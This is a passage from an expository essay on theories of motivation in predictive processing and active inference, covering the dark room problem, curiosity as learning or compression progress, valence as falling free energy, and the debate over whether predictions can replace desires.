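*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds a third kind of information gain, about which of several models is correct. Its simulated agent plays a game with three coloured balls. It can look at only one ball at a time, and it scores by naming the correct colour. The correct answer is the left ball's colour if the centre ball is red, the right ball's colour if the centre ball is blue, and green if the centre ball is green. The agent knows how everything in the game works except this rule, for which it starts with 81 candidates. It commits to one when the odds for it against all the others pass e¹⁶, or about nine million to one.

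Over 64 games, the fully curious agent needed an average of 19.4 trials to find the rule. An agent that sought information only about the colours of the balls, and not about parameters or models, needed 28.5. An agent that did not seek information failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games. Their average scores, measured as correct answers minus incorrect ones, were 150, 89 and 51 respectively. Curiosity about which model was correct made the most difference late in the search, when only a few plausible rules remained.

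In this example, the agent accepted errors early on to avoid them later. Its score tended to fall while it was searching, because there are more wrong answers than right ones and it learned from both. Once it had finished searching, it made almost no mistakes. But committing to a rule was risky, and in one game the agent settled on the wrong one after six trials.

The experiment shows less about how curiosity competes with other motives. The modellers gave the agent no preference for correct answers over incorrect ones until it had found the rule, so it could learn without risking anything it disliked. Without the information terms, it behaved at random. A more demanding test would compare the curious agent with one that explored only to get a high score later.

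### When curiosity gives no reason to leave

Adding an information term doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave the dark room. Information gain can't exceed the entropy of the forecast observations, so expected free energy can't fall below zero. If an agent prefers darkness with certainty and knows that the room is dark, staying has an expected free energy of zero, so no other plan can do better, however much information it would yield.

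*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a similar problem in a learning agent given a preference for changes that its model already predicts with confidence. If this agent minimised expected free energy in the standard way, it would choose the actions it expected to learn least from and stay where it expected the least surprise. Adjusting a scaling parameter makes the agent choose actions likely to improve its model instead, but the designers had to notice the problem and make this correction.

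Curiosity can also fail because of how the agent represents the world. In a linear-Gaussian model, where states change linearly and all uncertainty is bell-shaped, every action yields the same information gain. In the earlier temperature example, an agent whose belief has a precision of 9 reads a thermometer with a precision of 1. Its new belief has a precision of 10, whatever the reading and wherever the agent is. The gain is half the logarithm of the ratio of the new precision to the old, ½ ln (10 / 9) or about 0.05. Because the gain is the same everywhere, it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

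*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that curiosity returns if the sensor works better in some states than in others. If the thermometer had a precision of 9 in the next room, a reading there would yield ½ ln (18 / 9), or about 0.35, so the agent would have a reason to go there. An agent's curiosity therefore depends on its generative model as well as on the rule it uses to score plans.

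### Time horizons, poems and last trips

Among other objections to the argument from long-run error, Sun and Firestone say that it doesn't specify how long the long run is. Seth and colleagues write of "long temporal horizons" and "the future", and Sun and Firestone ask whether this means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They think that without an answer, the theory could accommodate nearly any result.

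The simulated rat's behaviour depended on how far ahead it planned. When Friston and colleagues made the cue in the first maze slightly unpleasant, the rat that planned two moves ahead still went to read it. The rat that planned one move ahead stayed in the centre and learned nothing, even though its score still included information gain. In another simulation, the rats knew where the shocks were and only had to reach the centre of the grid. Those that planned one or three moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier of unpleasant squares, while one that planned four moves ahead took the shortest route.

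Any particular model fixes a horizon, and its predictions can be wrong. Seth and colleagues give models of eye movements as an example, and add that experiments could distinguish between versions of expected free energy. This is a good defence of those models, but it doesn't support the general claim that people explore to reduce long-run error, because a theorist who chooses the horizon after seeing what people do can explain both exploring and staying at home.

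Sun and Firestone also point out that people replay favourite songs and reread favourite poems. The counting model implies that the hundredth reading of a poem would teach the reader almost nothing. A reader might still find new meanings in it, but that explains less convincingly why someone plays the same song every morning. A defender could say instead that the person has a prior preference for the song. That may be true, but then the preference explains the behaviour without any need for curiosity.

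Rollercoasters are a slightly different case, because a first ride does teach the rider something. But people who ride the same one every summer already know the track. They seem to enjoy being thrown about, and the theory would again have to treat this as a preference.

The most difficult of their examples is a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. The trip scores well on expected free energy because it is new. The formula doesn't require the information to be useful later, and Friston and colleagues say explicitly that it leads agents to seek more information than their tasks require. But the original reason for valuing information was that it would help the agent avoid surprise over a long future, which the patient doesn't have. A supporter can explain the trip by saying that people value information for its own sake. This may well be right, but it makes curiosity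 a basic motive rather than a means of reducing error.

Seth and colleagues concede part of this. They answer the question of whether their approach will explain rollercoaster riding and poetry reading with "In the details, perhaps not." Schwartenbeck and colleagues had also admitted in 2013 that their formula was not enough to explain the appreciation of fine art. Seth and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. They describe such behaviour as rare and argue that the free energy principle is a framework, not a testable hypothesis in itself. They think researchers should judge it by how many testable hypotheses it produces.

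Sun and Firestone reply with a comparison to behaviourism, which explained behaviour through reinforcement. They say that reinforcement isn't a hypothesis either, but the claim that it explains everything about people is one, and evidence can count against it. They also deny that art, adventure and charity are rare exceptions, since these are among the things that make people's lives meaningful.

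The framework defence is reasonable for a research programme, because a model of eye movements can be good even if it can't explain poetry. But the original claim was that minimising error underlies all motivation, and anyone who makes it can't set aside the motives that don't fit.

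## The view that agents value the rate at which error falls

Expected free energy makes an agent curious by having it forecast what it would learn from each plan. A simpler way to build a curious agent is to have it record its prediction errors and go wherever they have been falling fastest. On this view, agents value a fall in error rather than a low level of it. In a dark room, errors soon stop falling, so the agent has a reason to leave even if it is warm and well fed.

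### Learning progress

The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed this idea for robots that choose their own activities. Their robots seek learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls with experience. In a simple version, the robot records its error each time it tries an activity. It then compares the average error over its latest attempts with the average over the same number of attempts just before:

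progress = earlier average error − recent average error

The robot chooses the activity with the most progress. Suppose it has tried three:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting in a dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching random noise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rolling a ball | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An agent that minimised its prediction error would choose a dark room, where there is little to predict. An agent rewarded for error itself would keep watching random noise, which is the noisy TV problem. A robot rewarded for progress, meaning the rate at which its error falls, gets no reward from either because its error doesn't fall in either case, so it practises with a ball instead. Once its error with the ball levels off, the reward stops and it moves on, perhaps to throwing the ball.

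Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, draw on this work for a philosophical account of curiosity. They report that such robots learn large repertoires of skills efficiently and move from simple skills to complex ones without anyone setting the order. Oudeyer and his co-authors call the situations in which a robot learns fastest "progress niches". Whether a situation is a progress niche depends on the robot's body and on what it already knows, and the situation stops being one as the robot learns to predict it.

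However, progress is hard to measure over short periods. Suppose the noise is a series of fair coin tosses, and the robot scores an error of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. If it averages its error over four tosses at a time, the difference between two successive averages has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the robot will often seem to be making rapid progress at predicting the coin. Averaging over 400 tosses reduces the standard deviation to about 0.035, but the robot then takes much longer to notice real progress.

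An agent can also make the opposite mistake and abandon an activity it could learn. Someone learning to juggle might have average errors of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 over four periods. For the first three, their record looks the same as the record for random noise, so an agent that relied on it would give up just before improving. Designers can reduce this problem by making the agent occasionally choose an activity at random.

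### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a related measure based on how briefly an observer can describe its data. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he argues that data are interesting to an observer while it is learning to predict or compress them better.

Suppose an observer sees 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. If it treats each digit as a coin toss, it needs 1,000 bits to record them. Once it notices the pattern, it can store a short rule instead, which might take 50 bits, so it has made 950 bits of compression progress. A random sequence produces no progress, because it takes about 1,000 bits however long the observer studies it. A sequence whose pattern the observer already knows also produces none, because it takes only 50 bits from the start.

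Compression progress compares two models on the same data, whereas the robot's record compares errors on different data. If someone switches off a fan that was blowing the robot's ball about, the robot's errors fall, so its record shows progress even though it has learned nothing. Its compression progress is zero because its model hasn't changed.

The two measures also give different results for rote learning. Someone memorising a phone book would make fewer and fewer errors predicting the next number, so their learning progress could stay high for months. But the numbers contain almost no regularity, and remembering them takes about as much space as writing them down. Schmidhuber limits curiosity to data that are "non-random, non-arbitrary, regular", which fits the fact that few people want to memorise phone books.

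Schmidhuber applies his principle to infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians, but it explains less well why people replay favourite songs. He equates beauty with compressibility, and interestingness with the rate at which compressibility increases. A song that someone knows by heart can still be beautiful, but it is no longer interesting, and his proposed drive maximises interestingness.

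### Doing better than expected

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld want to explain why exploring feels good. They accept Friston's accounts of the dark room and of information gain, but they think these accounts do not explain why people enjoy visiting a new culture or how an agent decides how much precision to give each of its plans.

They answer both questions by proposing that agents feel how well they are doing at reducing error. An agent feels good when its error falls faster than it expected and bad when its error falls more slowly. Roughly,

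feeling = actual fall in error − expected fall in error

One example is someone with a broken leg who has to get around on crutches. They still get where they want to go, but much more slowly than they are used to, which is frustrating. If they expected their error to fall by 0.3 in an hour and it falls by 0.1, the feeling has a value of −0.2, even though the error is falling. Conversely, a sudden large error can feel good during a period of general improvement, because the agent takes it as a sign that there is something it can learn.

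These feelings then adjust precision. When things go worse than expected, the agent becomes less confident in its current plan and looks for another. Kiverstein and colleagues describe a beginner who joins a large swimming class in which most people can already do the breaststroke. Every exercise is too hard and the teacher has no time to help, so the beginner feels out of place and switches to an easier class. Someone insensitive to this feeling might stay in the wrong class for much longer.

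Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that Van de Cruys had made a closely related proposal, in which feelings guide an animal towards places where it can reduce its error most. Van de Cruys and colleagues later used this idea in their reply to Sun and Firestone to argue that people take on goals more readily when they are reducing error faster than expected, and that people prefer rich environments to dark rooms partly because they expect their error to keep falling there.

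An agent that looks for a place where it will do better than it expects must have two expectations, a baseline from past experience and a forecast for the particular place. If it had only the forecast, doing well there would just match its expectation. A swimmer used to improving by 0.1 per lesson might look forward to a new class because she forecasts an improvement of 0.3. But if her baseline then rises to 0.3, the same improvement stops feeling good. This seems true of some hobbies, but many people enjoy steady practice for years.

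Kiverstein and colleagues also apply their view to people who forecast elections and wars unusually well. They predict that these people succeed by paying attention to feelings about how their forecasts are going, and they quote Clark's description of these forecasters as "slope-chasers". Researchers could test this prediction, but the evidence the paper cites concerns the forecasters' accuracy, not their feelings.

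### Pleasantness as falling free energy

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, give a simpler formula for valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an emotion. They define it as the rate at which free energy falls:

valence = −dF/dt

Kiverstein and colleagues credit them with comparing the rate to an expected rate, but their formula does not. It treats any fall in free energy as pleasant and any rise as unpleasant.

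They distinguish particular emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. If an agent's free energy goes from 10 to 9, 7 and 4, it is falling faster each time, and the agent feels hope. If it goes from 10 to 7, 5 and 4, the fall is slowing, and the agent is happy. The agent feels fear when a rise speeds up and unhappiness when a rise slows down. It feels disappointment when free energy goes from falling to rising, and relief when it goes from rising to falling.

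Joffily and Coricelli tested whether valence could help an agent learn about a slot machine. For the first 100 trials, the machine paid out half the time. For the next 120, its chance of paying out switched between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 trials. The last 100 trials repeated the first 100. One simulated agent explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was. Another assumed the machine never changed, but became less certain of its estimate when its free energy rose and more certain when its free energy fell.

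With these emotional adjustments switched off, the second agent settled on a chance of 0.5 and missed all the changes. With them on, it followed the changes using a simpler model than the first agent's. The adjustments included a constant that represented mood, and a slightly negative mood worked best because it stopped the agent from becoming too certain. The experiment shows that the rate at which free energy changes can be a useful signal for learning, but it provides little evidence about motivation because neither agent chose anything.

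In 100 further simulations, the agent was more uncertain after hope or fear than after happiness or unhappiness. During the changeable period, the variance of its estimate averaged 1.07 after the first pair and 0.69 after the second. This matches the traditional view that hope and fear involve uncertainty, although the model's definitions of them don't mention uncertainty. But the emotions are labels for patterns in a program, and Joffily and Coricelli left comparisons with people's own reports to future work.

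Pleasant surprises are an obvious difficulty. Joffily and Coricelli imagine an old friend who moved far away and suddenly appears at the door. They answer that the visit is unpleasant at one level of the brain's model, because it violates expectations about where the friend is, but pleasant at a more abstract level, because it fulfils expectations about being close to loved ones. This could be true, but one could explain almost any mixture of feelings by choosing suitable levels. Joffily and Coricelli accept that researchers have to specify the model before they can test the theory.

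Lasting pain is a more serious problem. On this view, constant free energy is neutral whether it is high or low, so a toothache that has hurt equally all week should not be unpleasant. Kiverstein and colleagues can say that it is unpleasant because the sufferer expected it to ease. But someone who has lived with chronic pain for years may no longer expect it to ease, and it still hurts. The level of free energy therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it is falling.

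Other theories connect feelings to confidence. *What is mood?* associates pleasant states with increases in the precision of an agent's predictions about a future it can control. Control matters here because prisoners moved into solitary confinement can predict the consequences of their actions more precisely than before, but have less control over their lives and are unlikely to feel better.

In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) build a related idea into active inference. Their simulated agent infers its own valence from how confident it can be in its model of its actions. It therefore estimates how well it is doing, which Joffily and Coricelli's agents do not need to do.

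### What it would take for a fall in error to be felt

A weather-forecasting model's loss falls during training, and engineers can calculate how fast it is falling at every step. This gives no reason to think that the model enjoys being trained. Yet Joffily and Coricelli say that an agent can have valence without representing it, so the model seems to have positive valence under their definition.

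For an agent to feel its error falling, something in the agent would at least have to track how fast the error falls, and the result would have to affect what the agent does. Oudeyer and Kaplan's robots meet both conditions, because they calculate their progress and choose activities accordingly. Unless these robots feel pleasure, an agent needs something more to feel its error falling.

*Consciousness in active inference* argues that consciousness arises in a system that evaluates how well its model fits the world over several timescales, from adjusting a single movement to judging how much control it has overall. On this theory, a fall in error would be felt only if it formed part of such an evaluation. But a programmer could also write a program that makes these evaluations, and whether it would have experiences depends on whether the theory is correct.

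*Metacognitive Feelings* describes theories of this kind more cautiously, as providing "a computational equivalent of valence". Researchers could test how close the equivalence is by recording prediction error signals in people's brains, calculating how fast they change and comparing the results with what people say they feel, as Joffily and Coricelli suggest. A close match would be good evidence that the rate is connected with pleasantness, but it would not show whether the rate is the feeling, causes it or simply accompanies it. Experimenters would also have to separate falling error from other things that feel good, such as getting a reward.

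### Boredom and play

The clearest success of this view is its explanation of boredom. Kiverstein and colleagues describe a listener stuck in a concert hall during a symphony. The listener may be bored because the music is so familiar that there is nothing left to learn, or because it is too complex to follow. If agents value low error, we can explain why the complex symphony is unpleasant but not why the familiar one is. If they value the rate at which error falls, both are unpleasant for the same reason, which is that the listener's error isn't falling.

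However, boredom is unpleasant, and Joffily and Coricelli's definition makes a rate of zero neutral. A rate of zero feels bad only on Kiverstein and colleagues' version, in which the listener expected to make progress and didn't. If the listener expected error to fall by 0.2 and it doesn't fall, the feeling has a value of −0.2.

This view creates a new version of the dark room problem. Kiverstein and colleagues say that agents learn from experience how fast to expect their error to fall. Someone who has spent a month in the dark room should therefore have learned to expect no progress, and their boredom should fade. They might still leave if they remembered a better place, but nothing about the room would bother them. To explain why boredom lasts, a theorist has to say that people never quite stop expecting to improve. Van de Cruys and colleagues do appeal to an expectation that error will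 keep falling, but a theorist still has to explain why that expectation would survive long experience to the contrary, just as the expectation of food needed explaining.

Play is easier to explain. A child stacking blocks meets problems slightly beyond what they can predict, and each solution makes harder towers possible. Kiverstein and colleagues cite studies in which infants and rats preferred moderately complex things to very simple or very complex ones. That preference fits their view, although an animal could have it without keeping track of how fast it is learning.

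### When everything has been learned

An agent that seeks only progress has no reason to do one thing rather than another once it has learned everything it can. Every activity then scores zero, including staying in the dark room. Errors the agent can't reduce don't affect the score, so it would have no preference between random noise and silence.

In practice, people may seldom run out of things to learn, because the world is large and keeps changing. But they still have reasons to act when they do. For example, a baker who has made the same loaf for forty years still wants breakfast. Kiverstein and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the overall feeling of how well things are going from the appeal of particular opportunities, such as an apple within a hungry person's reach. They use the rate of error reduction to explain the overall feeling, so the apple's appeal needs a further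 explanation, such as an expectation of being fed.

### Creating error in order to reduce it

If falling error is good, an agent might raise its error just to bring it down again. Suppose a robot's error with a pile of blocks is 0. It scatters them, which raises its error to 1, and then works out where they went, which lowers it to 0 again. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the robot counts. If it counts rises as negative progress, its total over any period is

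(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (Eₙ₋₁ − Eₙ) = E₀ − Eₙ

Here E₀ is the error at the start and Eₙ the error at the end. The errors in between cancel, so the robot gains nothing by scattering the blocks. The same is true of Joffily and Coricelli's valence, which adds up to the total fall in free energy. But if the robot counts only falls in error, it gains 1 each time and could go on scattering blocks forever. It could do the same if it failed to record its error while scattering them.

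People sometimes create error in order to reduce it, as when they read detective novels, do crosswords or work up an appetite before dinner. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that generating more error while exploring can feel good. If the displeasure of rising error exactly cancelled the pleasure of falling error, a detective novel that left the reader no wiser would give no pleasure overall.

The view avoids this result if agents compare their error with the error they expected. Readers of detective novels expect to be confused, so the confusion doesn't feel bad, and a solution that is neater than expected feels good. But the same reasoning implies that someone who puts their hand in painfully hot water, knowing how much it will hurt, should not mind. They do mind, so the view still has to explain why some errors feel bad even when people expect them.

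### Whether the aim is still to minimise error

Kiverstein and colleagues present the rate at which error falls as part of minimising free energy. They argue that an agent that deals with its errors quickly will do better in the long run than a slower one. For example, an agent whose error goes from 1.0 to 0.4 and then 0.1 accumulates 1.5 units of error, while one whose error goes from 1.0 to 0.8 and then 0.6 accumulates 2.4.

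This shows that reducing errors quickly is useful to an agent that already has them, but not that the agent should look for more. An agent that stays in a fully predictable room has errors of 0, 0 and 0, so its total is lower than either of the others. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that error is unavoidable and that some errors are valuable for learning. This is a good reason to learn to deal with errors that are likely to come up anyway, but a weaker reason to seek out errors the agent could easily have avoided.

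If an agent can't affect its starting error, it can increase its total progress, E₀ − Eₙ, only by reducing its final error, so seeking progress and minimising error are equivalent. A baby learning to control its arms is in roughly this position, because it had no control over how unskilled it was at the start.

The aims of minimising error and reducing it quickly can conflict when an agent chooses which skill to practise. Suppose an adult could polish her piano playing, which would reduce her error from 0.2 to 0, or take up the violin, which would reduce it from 1.0 to 0.4. She would have less error on the piano at the start and at the end, but she would make three times as much progress on the violin. If she values progress, she will choose the violin. Her falling error may explain why she enjoys the lessons, but she can't have started them to minimise error, because she would have made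 no errors on the violin if she had never played it.

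## The view that prediction cannot replace desire

An adult who takes up the violin may enjoy her progress, but that doesn't explain why she started. Most people would say she wanted to play. Critics of predictive processing think any theory of motivation needs such desires, because a prediction represents only what will happen, and an agent also needs to represent what is worth bringing about. Supporters have replied to most of the critics' arguments, but their most successful reply gives agents something that works much like a desire.

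### Forecasting hunger and acting on it

Klein's basic argument, quoted by Sun and Firestone, is that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". Supporters of prediction-error minimisation answer that a hungry person also has a deeper or more precise prediction of being fed, which only eating can fulfil. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that such proposals are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. They look empirically inadequate in cases like the hunger striker, who is hungry but doesn't eat.

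As Junker and colleagues summarise it, the charge of intractability is that an agent without values has to choose between actions using long series of conditional predictions about what it will do in which circumstances. Suppose that ten kinds of food may each be present or absent. An agent that gives each food a value needs ten numbers, and it eats the available food with the highest value. An agent with a separate prediction for each situation needs 1,023 predictions, one for every combination that includes at least one food.

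A supporter can reply that the agent doesn't have to store a prediction for every combination. It could store one prediction for each of the ten foods, that it will eat that food, and rank these predictions by precision. This makes the choice tractable, but the precisions then serve the same function as values. Klein compares the simplicity of predictive theories with that of the simplest universal computers, which can compute anything computable with very few states and symbols, but only if someone encodes the input in a complicated way. In his view, the simplicity of such a machine is no reason to think that the mind works like one.

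In 2020, Klein added an argument about speed. In standard versions of predictive processing, each level of the brain sends only its prediction error to the level above. Klein imagines someone who opens their front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal indicates only whether a guess is right, the higher level has to keep guessing until it is right. With 1,024 possible objects at the door, that would take about 500 guesses on average, although ten bits would be enough to identify the elephant. A signal that gave the full difference between the guess and the elephant would solve this, but it would be as long as a description of the elephant. Klein credits MacKay, an early writer on cybernetics, with identifying this trade-off, and points out that someone facing a lion needs an answer quickly.

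This argument supports caution about error signals more than it supports desires. Elephants are rare, so a brain that sends long signals only when something unexpected happens could still save a lot on ordinary days. A brain with desires would face the same trade-off if it perceived the world by correcting its predictions. Klein accepts that error signals work well in some areas, including motor control and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It is harder to answer his more general point that a formula can describe behaviour accurately without identifying the mechanism behind it, and that any real mechanism must work within the brain's limits on space, speed and energy.

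### Doing the work of both belief and desire

Someone reaching for a mug must track both where their hand is and where they want it to be. On Clark's account, the brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug and lowers the precision of signals that indicate otherwise. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single state can't represent both positions at once. They also point out that precision is zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it.

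Suppose the mug is 30 centimetres away, the hand has travelled 15, and the prediction that the hand is at the mug has nine times the precision of the senses. The brain then estimates that the hand has travelled 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 15 = 28.5 centimetres. If someone knocks the hand back by 10 centimetres, the estimate falls by only one. Yet people notice such disturbances and correct for them while they are still reaching. Klein makes a more extreme version of this objection in *What do predictive coders want?* If what people perceive is the brain's best current prediction, they would have to hallucinate their goals to pursue them, which he calls absurd.

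A supporter might answer that the brain discounts signals from the muscles and joints but still trusts the eyes. This could explain how people correct a reach they can see. However, the brain would then have an accurate visual estimate of the hand's position and a different prediction that drives the muscles, which is close to having a belief and a desire. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and argue only that at least one level must.

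They also cite clinical evidence. People with drug addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases show that people can be motivated to act without expecting pleasure or success, but a predictive theory doesn't have to equate motivation with that expectation. The drug user might predict both that the drug will be unpleasant and that she will take it. A patient on a locked ward who craves a drug but is certain she won't get any would be a harder case for the theory, because she doesn't expect to take it.

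### Explanations that fit any behaviour

If a theorist can explain any action by adding a suitable prediction, the theory may be trivial. Sun and Firestone compare this problem with a dispute from the 1950s between the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music in private, and that children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes, though nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves, because they find these activities rewarding. Chomsky replied that this is false if talking to oneself isn't rewarding, and empty if "rewarding" just means that people do it.

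Sun and Firestone think that predictions about oneself raise the same dilemma. On this theory, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and seek company because their brains predict that they won't be alone. If people don't really make these predictions, the explanations are false. If the only evidence for a prediction is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, no behaviour could count against the theory. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) reach a similar verdict in *Testable or bust*. They describe predictive processing as a universal modelling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom, and conclude that it is a computational framework, not a unifying theory.

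Junker and colleagues show how easily a theorist can give explanations of this kind. They consider a donkey exactly halfway between two equally attractive bales of hay, with equally precise predictions of eating each. If the donkey goes left, a supporter could say that its prediction of going left must have been slightly more precise. The donkey is a weak counterexample, because a little noise in its brain would break the tie. But someone who infers the precision from the choice can't then use it to explain the choice.

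Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the traditional view is no better. They treat everyday explanations of charity as nearly circular and complain that beliefs and desires interact "in some unspecified way". This complaint is partly right, because a theorist who can freely invent both a belief and a desire can explain any single action. If a woman takes an umbrella on a sunny day, perhaps she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain, or perhaps she knows it won't and wants some shade.

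However, theorists can test such explanations by changing what someone believes and observing what they do next. Suppose a donor discovers that her charity is a fraud, but her friends don't know. She should switch to another charity if she wanted to help the poor, but she has less reason to switch if she wanted her friends to think her generous. A predictive theory can pass the same kind of test if researchers can measure a prediction separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. The triviality charge therefore counts against many explanations that supporters have offered, but not against every one they could offer.

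Sun and Firestone also ask why anyone should want to redescribe the mind in terms of prediction. Skinner at least had a reason to talk about reinforcement, since he thought that appeals to inner mental states were unscientific. One possible reason, which Yon and colleagues mention, is that the mathematics of free energy applies to bacteria and birch trees as well as to brains, so it may help scientists connect psychology with the rest of biology. But mathematics that general is unlikely to settle whether people have desires.

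### Optimism and smuggled desires

Sun and Firestone quote Hohwy's claim that what it takes to maintain homeostasis determines which states people expect to be in. If so, the Homeostatic Room, with its drip and thermostat, should be ideal for anyone who minimises surprise. To explain why people would leave, a supporter of this view has to add optimistic predictions, such as that they will see friends or go on a hike.

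Sun and Firestone argue that these additions covertly reintroduce desires into the theory. Being optimistic roughly means predicting that what one wants will happen. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation, whereas someone more sociable would predict a feast with friends. Both predictions count as optimistic because the two people want different things. A supporter also can't define optimism as predicting whatever evolution favours, because the ascetic's expectations don't follow evolutionary drives.

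A supporter can avoid this objection by not calling the predictions that agents act to fulfil "optimistic", as Fisher and Hohwy (2024) recommend in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*. They point out that people can wish for bad outcomes as well as good ones, and that an agent drawn to dark rooms would fulfil its predictions by sitting in one. They reserve "optimism" for a tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Psychologists often measure this tendency by checking whether people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad.

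A theorist can avoid a circular definition by saying that the ascetic predicts solitude and the sociable person predicts company, without calling either prediction good. But if these predictions match what each person wants, they explain little until the theorist has an independent account of how each one arose.

Fisher and Hohwy offer a different explanation of why agents leave the dark room. They think agents believe, at a deep level, that order tends to break down. The longer an agent stays in the room, the less it trusts what it knows about the room. Eventually the room seems so uncertain that the agent leaves, optimistically believing it will be safer elsewhere for a while.

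This explanation doesn't depend on a desire for hikes or friends, but it has other problems. A month in which nothing happened would be good evidence that the room is stable, so the agent would have to keep believing in growing disorder despite that evidence. The same belief would give people a reason to leave a comfortable home. And it doesn't explain why someone who left would go hiking with friends rather than move to another dark room.

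### Predictions that people try to prevent

People often make predictions that they hope won't come true. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who, knowing herself, predicts that she will drink too much on an evening out, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. But if predicting that one will eat makes one eat, her prediction should make her drink more, and her friends, who now also expect her to drink too much, should encourage her.

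Sun and Firestone consider two replies. One is that she doesn't know her own mind and really predicts that she will stay fairly sober. This is hard to believe when she has just told her friends the opposite. The other is that she predicts she will either drink too much or stop herself. But either outcome would fulfil this prediction, so the theory would still have to explain why she tries to bring about one rather than the other.

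They also describe an investor who expects a stock-market crash and does nothing to cause one, and a voter who expects her candidate to lose but doesn't canvass for the opponent. Van de Cruys and colleagues' theory can explain the investor's inaction. They claim that a prediction works as a goal only if the agent is confident that it can fulfil the prediction, and one ordinary investor can't crash the market. But the drinker could easily fulfil her prediction, so if such confidence were enough to turn a prediction into a goal, she would go straight to the bar.

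Active inference models that separate prior preferences from forecasts do better. Suppose the drinker's preferences give a probability of 0.1 to drinking too much and 0.9 to not doing so. If she goes out as usual, she forecasts a 0.8 chance of drinking too much. If she takes precautions, she still forecasts a 0.6 chance. The risk of each plan, or the mismatch between its forecast and her preferences, is

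as usual: 0.8 ln (0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 ln (0.2 / 0.9) = 1.36

with precautions: 0.6 ln (0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 ln (0.4 / 0.9) = 0.75

She favours the precautions because they have the lower risk, even though she expects to drink too much either way. The investor and the voter are no longer puzzling either. Nothing the investor does affects the chance of a crash, so her forecast gives her no reason to favour one plan over another. The voter wants her candidate to win, and canvassing for the opponent would only increase the risk of her candidate losing.

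This answers Sun and Firestone's objection, but only because the prediction no longer drives the action. The drinker's prediction that she will drink too much functions like an ordinary belief, and her preference for staying sober like an ordinary desire.

### Whether the theory has to reject desires

Junker and colleagues argue that predictive processing has split into two theories without most people noticing. In the older theory, a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire. In the newer one, agents choose plans by expected free energy and store their preferences (the parameters C) separately from their beliefs about how the world works (the parameters A and B).

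Junker and colleagues conclude that these preferences have all the functional characteristics of desires. They guide the agent's choices, lead it to change the world when the world doesn't match them, and can change independently of its beliefs. According to their summary, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued in 2022 that some terms in the formula for expected free energy play the role that everyday psychology gives to desires. Junker and colleagues are more concerned with scientific theories of action and with how an agent could come to want something new.

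Supporters often describe preferences as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston claim in a textbook that this "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". Junker and colleagues quote this claim and reply that "belief" in these models means any probability distribution, whatever the agent uses it for. Similarly, an architect's plan and a surveyor's drawing might show the same house, but if the building differs, the surveyor should correct the drawing, while the builders should correct the building.

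Another possible reason to reject desires is the free energy principle. Clark described the view that "there are neither goals nor reward signals as such" as a desert landscape, though he resisted it. Junker and colleagues think whether the principle rules out desires depends on what it means. If it describes a mechanism that every organism must have, and that mechanism is incompatible with desires, then there are no desires. If it means only that organisms behave as if they minimise free energy, it also applies to organisms that behave this way because they have desires.

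Friston's comparison with the principle of least action fits the weaker claim better. Klein reaches a similar conclusion in *What do predictive coders want?* He argues that the free-energy principle may avoid the dark room problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world. He adds that real animals could then have many kinds of motivational state, some of which might depend on their bodies and surroundings as well as their brains.

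Supporters can therefore keep the mathematics and accept desires. But they then have to give up the claim in *Beyond desire?* that a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire, which made the theory seem radical. Yon and colleagues suggested that models which predict future states and actions separately could restore the distinction between the two. They would welcome this, but they warn that minimising error would then only partly unify the sciences of mind and life.

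### Learning what to want

The most ambitious reply from Van de Cruys and colleagues is that agents learn their goals by inference, as they learn everything else. They say people often work out what they value by observing their own behaviour. If this is right, the theory can explain where desires come from, even if its models have to store them separately.

Junker and colleagues examine a 2021 simulation by Sajid and others that tries to ground motivation in prediction-error minimisation. The agent first explores and learns how its environment works. It then learns its preferences by counting outcomes, and comes to prefer those it observes most often. As it becomes more certain of its preferences, it explores less and seeks out the outcomes it has learned to prefer.

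To show what is wrong with this rule, Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. At first it orders at random and keeps a tally. Suppose that after ten dinners it has had spaghetti four times and two other dishes three times each. The tally now slightly favours spaghetti, so the agent orders it more often, which widens spaghetti's lead. Eventually the agent concludes that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and it eats nothing else for the rest of its life, regardless of how the spaghetti tastes.

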